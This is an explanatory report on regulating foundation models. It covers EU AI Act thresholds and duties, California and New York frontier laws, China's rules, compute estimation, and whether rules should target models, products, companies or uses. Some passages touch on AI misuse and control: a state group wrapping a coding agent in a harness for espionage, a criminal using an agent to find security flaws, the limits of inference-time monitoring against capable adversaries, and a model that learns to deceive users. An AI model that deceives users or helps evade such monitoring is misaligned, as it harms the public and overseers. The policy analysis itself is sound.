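# Open questions in foundation model governance: what remains unsettled about regulating general-purpose AI models

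## What foundation models are and which rules apply to them now

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can do many tasks and be built into many products. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, when single models had begun to serve as the base for applications that the models' developers had not individually planned. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Other foundation models generate images or videos from written descriptions.

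Governments have begun to write laws specifically for these models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to them since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027, and China has regulated generative AI services for the public since 2023. Despite these laws, people still disagree about what the law should regulate, when a model is dangerous enough for extra duties, and who is responsible for it once other firms have changed it.

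A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set by training. In the main training run, called pre-training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the developer's computers compare the prediction with the real word and adjust the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. They repeat this over trillions of words. The method is called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it by hand. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, some arithmetic, the conventions of computer code and much else, which makes it general-purpose. Developers then usually train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, which is called fine-tuning.

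Several laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of the model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens requires 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

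The law also distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the product built around it, including the interface, instructions, tools and safeguards. Most people use models only through systems such as ChatGPT, which runs on a GPT model.

### Why one-purpose law fits badly

Much of product-safety law assumes that a manufacturer knows what its product is for. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, can test the pump for its intended use, write instructions for that use, and answer a regulator who asks whether the pump is safe for it. The AI Act's rules for AI systems rest on the same assumption, and the provider's own description of a system's intended purpose largely decides which duties apply. According to a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats even a system presented as broadly applicable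 as high-risk unless the provider excludes the high-risk uses.

A foundation model has no single intended use for that reasoning to start from, so its developer cannot accurately name one to test for. The hospital or bank that uses the model knows the use, but it did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect the weights. The knowledge needed for a proper safety judgement is therefore split among several companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for placing any duties on model makers, since firms that build on a model need to understand it before they can meet their own obligations.

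### One model, five organisations

Suppose a developer in California trains the 70-billion-parameter model above. A cloud company hosts it and sells access in Europe. A software firm in Munich fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of CVs, job adverts and interview notes. A start-up in Lyon builds the fine-tuned model into a hiring tool that scores applicants, and a hospital in Madrid uses the tool to decide which nurses to interview. One applicant gets a low score because of a two-year gap in her CV, when she was raising a child. The fault may lie in the original training text, the Munich firm's data, the start-up's instructions to the model, or the hospital's willingness to rely on the score, and the applicant cannot tell which.

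EU law gives each of the five a role. The Californian developer is the model's provider, which the law defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, and the European Commission counts access through a cloud service. The Commission also considers a developer who uploads a model to someone else's online repository to be its provider still, and by the same logic the cloud company here should be only a host.

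The Munich firm is a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes a model. It would become a provider only if its changes were significant, and the Commission's indicative threshold for that is a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/150,000 of the original training compute. To reach a third, the firm would have to train the model on about five trillion tokens, which a maker of recruitment software is unlikely to do.

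The start-up in Lyon is the provider of an AI system, and the hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Here the Act's rules again depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Under the draft guidance, according to Mayer Brown, a tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk where its scores are the main input to the decision. A tool that spots discriminatory wording in a job advert is not high-risk, although it could be built on the same fine-tuned model.

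### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

The AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however it reaches the market, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data as a typical feature, not a requirement. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

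None of this specifies how general a model must be to qualify. The European Commission judged that nobody could list every task a model must be able to perform, so its guidelines give an indicative test instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text. The Commission includes models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It includes image and video generators on the weaker ground that their output is flexible enough to serve many purposes.

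The 10^23 figure is based on a recital in the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, should count as general. Compute combines size and data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, so the Commission looked for the amount of compute typically used to train such a model. By the rule of thumb above, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had consulted the public on a different value, when its reference examples still included several models below 10^23. It dropped those examples because they came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover.

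The Commission's examples show how the test works. A language model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere is likely a general-purpose model, because it meets the compute threshold and generates text, and its broad training data also supports that classification. A model trained with the same amount of compute specifically to transcribe speech also meets the threshold and produces text, so it should be in scope on the test alone. But the Commission considers it out of scope if transcribing is all it can do competently.

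Meeting the threshold creates an expectation that a model is general-purpose, but whether it counts as one still depends on the definition's vague wording. The European Commission's guidelines allow exceptions in both directions: a model may be narrow despite exceeding the threshold, or general despite falling below it. The Commission's short announcement, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), presents the test as if it settled the matter. Suppose a transcription model could also translate what it hears, summarise a meeting and answer questions about it. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify at what point in that sequence it would stop being a narrow tool.

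The compute threshold can also miss capable small models. For the 10^23 test, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and the compute used to train the larger model does not count. A distilled model could therefore stay below the threshold while writing, translating and programming competently. It would still be a general-purpose model under the Act's definition, but its developer could not tell that from the threshold. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may later take benchmarks, meaning standard tests of ability, into account. That seems the right direction, although someone would also have to set and justify a pass mark for each benchmark.

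The guidelines also define what counts as a single model when its provider keeps changing it. A model begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A provider that fine-tunes its model every two weeks therefore has one model and one set of documents to keep up to date, but if it starts again with a new pre-training run, it has a second model.

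The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. There is some doubt about which version is current, because the Commission's publication page dates the guidelines 18 July 2025, while Mayer Brown dates them 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Mayer Brown's dates are probably mistakes, since the threshold and compliance dates the firm describes match the 2025 text.

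### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for models come in two tiers. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Providers must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it, and providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents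 and protect the model against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, loss of human control over models, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Providers can show compliance with both tiers by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by explaining to the AI Office how they comply by other means.

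According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

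The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the dates for high-risk systems but not those for models. Hiring tools and other high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, and AI safety components in regulated products until 2 August 2028. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. In the chain from California to Madrid, the model developer has had to document its model since 2025, but the start-up whose tool scores the nurses has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it. According to Mayer Brown's account of the amendment, the rules may not apply to that tool at all if the start-up puts it into service before then and makes no significant design changes afterwards.

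California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing an earlier bill the year before. It defines a foundation model much as the European law does (broad training data, generality of output, adaptability to a wide range of tasks), but it applies only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or faster if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a written plan for testing and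 containing catastrophic risks, and provide an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. The law does not cover the 70-billion-parameter model, which used about one-sixteenth of the threshold compute, and an unfair score for a nurse would not meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The agreed amendments remove the ban, cut the top penalty to $3 million and adopt California's two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The amended act is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is still somewhat stricter than California's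 SB 53. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas SB 53 requires them to describe their approach, and they must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is at imminent risk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. The federal Justice Department could still challenge both state laws, because a presidential order of December 2025 directed it to contest state AI laws.

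China regulates generative AI mainly through the services offered to the public, and it has no compute threshold. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies in July 2023, have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, but not organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, respect intellectual property and personal information, and keep prohibited content out of the results, including political content and incitement to violence. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.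 Separate rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and markers in the file's metadata.

| Rule and start date | Who is covered | What triggers the duties | What is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (August 2025; fines since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Significant generality; indicative test of more than 10^23 FLOP plus language, image or video generation | Technical documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
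| EU AI Act, Article 55 (same dates) | Providers of models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Article 53 duties plus model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Frontier developers; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Foundation model above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, also a public safety framework and a whistleblower channel |
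| New York RAISE Act, with agreed amendments (due January 2027) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Foundation model above 10^26 FLOP | Detailed safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| China's Interim Measures (August 2023) | Providers of generative AI services in mainland China | Offering the service to the public; extra duties if it can sway opinion or mobilise people | Lawful training data, content controls, labels; with the extra duties, a security assessment and algorithm filing |

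## Whether to regulate the model, the product, the company or the use

A law on foundation models can attach its duties to any of four main targets. A model rule applies to the trained model, and might require its developer to test it for dangerous abilities and keep the weights secure. A system rule applies to a product built around a model and puts the duties on the product's maker. A company rule applies to a developer because of a characteristic of the firm, such as how much it spends on AI, and can cover everything the firm does, including how it vets its staff. A use rule applies to an activity, such as scoring job applicants, regardless of what software is used.

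Whether a rule applies to the model, the product, the company or the use makes a difference when a product is much more capable than the model inside it. Suppose a ten-person firm in Tallinn rents access to a Californian developer's model and builds a coding agent, a program that lets the model work on software step by step with little supervision. The firm gives the model a debugger, a place to run programs and a memory of earlier attempts, and sets 20 copies to work on each problem and check one another's answers. On a test program with 20 hidden security flaws, the model alone finds 3 and the agent finds 15. An electricity company then uses the agent to check its own control software, while a criminal with a stolen account uses it to look for a way to break into someone else's control software.

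A rule on models would apply to the Californian developer, which tested its model before the agent existed. A rule on systems would apply to the Tallinn firm, whose engineering accounted for the difference between three flaws and 15. A rule on companies would also apply to the developer, but a threshold set for large developers would exclude a firm of ten people. A rule on uses would treat the electricity company and the criminal differently, although both run the same software. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent of this kind and concludes that its maker is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility.

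### The argument for model rules

The case for regulating models rests on three premises: dangerous capabilities arise in training, only a few firms can afford to train the most capable models, and a safeguard built into a model protects every product that uses the model. Caputo (2025) describes the approach as attractive in practice because regulators can tell who is scaling up training from the resources it takes. They can also roughly predict the resulting capabilities, because performance has risen regularly with training compute. The burden then falls on large companies that can bear it rather than on users.

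Goemans and colleagues doubt that the first premise holds as well as it used to. They point to "non-model gains", improvements that come from neither pre-training nor the standard training after it. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some duties moved to firms that build on its models, though much of their evidence comes from outside the company.

Some of these gains come from extra computation at run time. One technique brought a four-billion-parameter Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Other gains come from tools and surrounding software. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to find a zero-day, a security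 flaw unknown to the software's makers. Still other gains come from restricted material such as classified data on pathogens. Outsiders can hardly measure these, but Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

The contribution of the surrounding software, often called a harness or scaffold, is easier to test, but the results conflict. In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) list nine harnesses that ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%, a gap they compare to the difference between model generations. But these are leaderboard entries, many of them from the companies that make the harnesses. The survey *From Question Answering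 to Task Completion* (2026) finds similarly large gaps on the same leaderboard, treats them as observational, and concludes that agents still need a strong model.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a controlled comparison, found that the harness had a much smaller effect. It ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the harder tasks, switching harness changed about as many results as running the same harness again. On a larger set of 445 tasks, most differences between two harnesses were within five points, even though one of the three gives the model only a command-line tool. The choice of model mattered far more. On the 45 hardest tasks, the weakest model solved between 10 and 15, and the strongest between 36 and 38. Liu and Han suggest that faulty connections between harness and benchmark may help explain the large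 effects in earlier studies. In one of those studies, a single harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when the researchers connected it properly.

There were exceptions. One harness trailed by eight to nine points with one model but led another harness by 14 points with a different model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs, had a similar result to the controlled comparison. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded and the harness explained 0.3%, while the task accounted for much of the rest.

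For ordinary coding, a developer that tests its model with a simple harness will probably learn most of what its customers' products can do. This makes the case for regulating the model stronger than Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. But the experiments compared general-purpose harnesses and did not test a specialised system like Big Sleep or a twentyfold increase in run-time computation. An agent like the Tallinn firm's is possible but probably unusual, and Goemans and colleagues say that most products do not advance frontier capabilities.

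The second premise, that few firms train the strongest models, is still true, but it is now a weaker reason for regulators to watch only those firms. A harness costs little to build compared with a model, and its design spreads freely once someone publishes it. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a spying campaign. Goemans and colleagues concede that the best-known gains used models at or near the frontier, which leaves the model as the main point of control. But they argue that more people become able to do dangerous things as weaker models improve, even if the most dangerous systems still depend on the strongest models. Caputo had a different worry in early 2025, that pre-training was ceasing to drive progress and regulators would have less to track, but base models have kept improving since then.

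The third premise holds best for models that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. If the developer trains such a model to refuse to help with nerve agents, every product built on it inherits the refusal. But the developer can only guard against abilities it has found. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a developer's test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone with a better harness or more computation may get more out of it. They accept that this also strengthens the case for controlling access, because a developer that cannot predict what others will get the model to do has good reason to choose who can use it. Some harms also depend on decisions that no change to the model could settle, such as how much weight the Madrid hospital gives its hiring tool's scores.

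Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules on models and add to them. Developers would assess what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. They would retest released models when new techniques appear, work with national security agencies that hold restricted data, and put more effort into forecasting. Companies whose products add a lot of capability would run their own evaluations, although it would be difficult to identify them among the many firms that build on models.

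### Rules for products, including while they run

EU law already has duties for product makers, but they fit the builder of a harness badly. The Commission's test for when a downstream modifier becomes a model provider is based on training compute, and Riegler and colleagues point out that a harness uses none. If the Tallinn firm sells its agent, it is the provider of an AI system, but the heavier duties apply only if the use is high-risk. If it keeps the agent for internal testing, it may never have put anything on the market. Riegler and colleagues would give the duty to assess a system to whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes how, when the boundary between models and systems is vague, duties can fall on the wrong firm, on two firms at once, or on none. Agents make this worse because different firms often supply the parts.

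A rule could also apply to inference, the running of a trained model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty mechanisms for governing it. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify reports of what it is doing, and seven limit or stop it. The technical building blocks for fifteen are already in commercial use. The large providers count the tokens each customer uses, cap the rate of requests, filter outputs and suspend accounts, largely for billing and to prevent abuse. Two more, including a way for secure hardware to certify which model produced an answer, need integration work. Two need years of research, and Ansari rates the last, measuring the energy used by each request, as speculative.

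This matters for the coding agent because every request it makes passes through servers run by the developer or a cloud company. That company could notice an account searching an unfamiliar program for flaws and cut it off, without knowing anything about the harness. Since few companies host the strongest closed models, regulating hosts would keep part of the advantage claimed for regulating models.

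Ansari cautions that the figure of fifteen counts building blocks, which are some way from controls that a regulator could audit and an opponent could not defeat. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a highly capable one, and none against a state that runs the model itself. Most of the mechanisms do not apply to a model run on someone's own computer, because its use does not pass through a provider's servers.

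The evidence is also limited in places. Ansari searched the documentation of four vendors (Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) by keyword. A second person checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, but nobody checked the ratings against different opponents. Goemans and colleagues add that a cloud company may breach privacy law or its own contracts by inspecting what its customers run.

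### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the law should mainly cover large AI developers and treat their models and products as part of what those firms do. Some serious risks do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a very capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

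Some supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers to banks. What a drugmaker does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine riskier, so the law can approve medicines one by one. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. They argue that a widely used AI system also needs continuous attention because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

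Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which the European Commission's guidelines must do. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered developer would regularly report any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its models. It would also report major decisions likely to add a lot of capability, whether it described them as releasing a model, changing one or building one into a product.

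One illustrative proposal for regulating companies would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal estimates that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Start-ups would be exempt, and legislators could track spending more easily than changes in training methods, including the run-time techniques that compute thresholds miss. The sample wording still depends partly on models, because it counts only spending on those meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks with reasoning comparable to a typical person's. Someone would therefore have to decide which projects qualify, although the decision would hardly matter for a firm that spends tens of billions of dollars.

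A developer might try to avoid company-based rules by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan say company rules would still be needed for the leaders, but admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else. The coding agent raises the same problem on a small scale, because the Tallinn firm will never spend $1 billion. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing companies could protect incumbents, and that internal procedures can turn into box-ticking.

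The US executive branch is considering an approach close to regulating the company. According to Lawfare, a self-regulatory body would set rules that bind all frontier developers with the force of law. The body would enforce these rules itself, and developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics expect the body either to stifle the industry or to be captured by it.

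### Rules for uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and repair software, and each use carries a different risk: unsuitable content, leaked client secrets or insecure code. A rule that covers all three has to ignore what makes each one risky and rely on technical features such as size and training compute, which makes it broad but shallow. Rules on uses can draw on laws that already govern hiring, lending and housing.

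They also argue that technical rules invite evasion. For example, EU law on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law targeted. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, makes a more practical case for treating the use of AI separately from its development, because domestic regulation of use is already under way and broadly feasible, while global rules on frontier development are very hard to verify.

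Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating use because some dangers are built into a model before anyone uses it. If a model learns in training to deceive people, its users will probably not notice, and they may be the ones deceived. Legislators would also have to foresee what people will do with a technology that keeps gaining new uses. They add that use rules can cost more than model rules because far more organisations have to comply. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs or services. Read literally, it might have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advert.

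The Texas example shows a badly drawn definition more than a flaw in regulating uses. The Commission's draft guidance on hiring tools uses a much narrower test, based on whether a tool's scores are the main input to the decision. The point about training is harder to answer, and Wang and colleagues partly accept it. They would allow technical rules if rules on uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They suggest an engineered pandemic as one harm that might qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses may need new laws. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely catastrophic harm is and how much to spend on preventing it. Evidence could narrow the disagreement about likelihood, but how much to spend before that evidence arrives is a political choice.

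### How existing laws combine them

No major law relies on just one of the four. The AI Act combines rules for models, systems and uses, while California and New York pair a model threshold with a revenue test. California also requires the company, as an employer, to provide a whistleblower channel. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a model threshold with company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the US advocacy group ARI, three states now have laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers.

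| What the rule attaches to | What it tends to miss | Where existing law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Capability that others add after release; harms that depend on the setting | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55; the 10^26 FLOP tests in California and New York |
| Product | Systems built for in-house use; dangers hidden inside a rented model | AI Act duties for high-risk systems; China's rules for public AI services |
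| Company | Small firms with powerful products; dangerous models behind the frontier | The $500 million revenue tests and company safety plans in California and New York |
| Use | Dangers that arise in training; uses nobody foresaw | The AI Act's high-risk uses; China's extra duties for services that can sway opinion |

Regulating all four still leaves gaps. The Californian and New York laws do not apply to the Tallinn firm because it trained no frontier model. In the EU, a general coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its maker has only light duties. Only the firm knows that its agent finds 15 flaws where the model finds three, and none of these laws clearly requires it to measure the difference or tell anyone. General laws on product liability, data protection and consumer protection would still apply to it, and Goemans and colleagues say these often require product makers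 to manage such risks already.

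## When a model is dangerous enough for extra duties

A law on models has to identify which ones need the heaviest duties, ideally before they do any harm. The EU and California both use training compute for this. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a model below that threshold doesn't qualify, however capable it turns out to be. The EU's test is based on capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the test, but the provider can contest this, and the Commission can add models below that figure.

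### How a model enters the EU's top tier

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the products that other firms build on the models. High-impact capabilities are "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The definition therefore compares a model with other models and does not require any specific dangerous ability.

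The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, gives two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

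Suppose a developer in Paris decides on 1 March to spend 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP on a new model and plans to start training on 1 May. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission reasons in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that developers can estimate the total compute before training starts because they allocate computing resources in advance. The Paris firm would therefore have to notify the Commission by 15 March, before it starts training. It must give the expected compute to two significant figures and explain how it reached that number.

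A developer that expects to use only 8 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to report yet. It must keep checking, because its own later fine-tuning counts toward the total and could push the model over the threshold after release.

The Paris firm can argue in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. It also advises firms to include details such as how they selected the training data, which tools the model will use and how much text it can take in at once. Safeguards do not help the firm's case. If the firm argues that its model will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, the Commission will treat the refusal as a way of managing a risk that the firm must still assess. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers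 the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the firm, which must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

Video generators are hard to classify because the definition does not specify which capabilities to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP, although it inferred this from the quality of the videos and the companies' computing resources. Their makers could argue that a model that only makes videos cannot match the most advanced models, which write software and answer scientific questions. The Commission could reply that these were among the most advanced video models and that fake footage spreads easily. The makers probably have the better argument, because the Commission holds that language gives a model the widest abilities.

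The European Commission can designate models that are not covered by the presumption. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. For these models, the extra duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it and did not. In that case the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

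### How to count the operations

The rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

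DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold, and Epoch AI gives the same figure. Both models are from 2024, and the leading developers have since moved well beyond them.

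The words "for each token" matter for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks of parameters. Using its total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold and 18 times the correct estimate. The European Commission's guidelines define N as the total number of parameters, but they offer the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer that overlooked that restriction could notify the Commission about a model that was well below the threshold.

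Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes in its examples, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need a little over three weeks.

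The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could reasonably report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was slightly above 10^25. This affects six models on Epoch AI's list, which have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under the guidelines, a developer that generates private training data with another model must count that computation toward the 10^25 threshold, along with the operations that update the model's own parameters. This includes the computation used to generate data it throws away. For example, if it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the computation used for publicly available synthetic data, safety tests, failed experiments, or reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

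Here is how the two thresholds treat some of these models:

| Model | Estimated training compute | EU presumption (above 10^25 FLOP) | California's definition (above 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |
| The 70-billion-parameter model in the hiring example | 6.3 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered |
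| Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Covered | Covered |

California also applies a revenue test, so if two firms trained identical models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, only a firm with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework. This protects young companies, but a firm's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale could train the world's most capable model and still avoid most of the duties. The EU's presumption has the opposite weakness, because it treats a start-up or university consortium with a model just above 10^25 FLOP like the largest developers.

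### Why regulators use compute

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, lists four advantages of training compute. Compute roughly predicts capability and identifies the firms with the most resources, as discussed in the case for model rules. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, whereas most other evidence about a model comes later. Finally, outsiders can check the figure, and a cloud company might be able to confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets.

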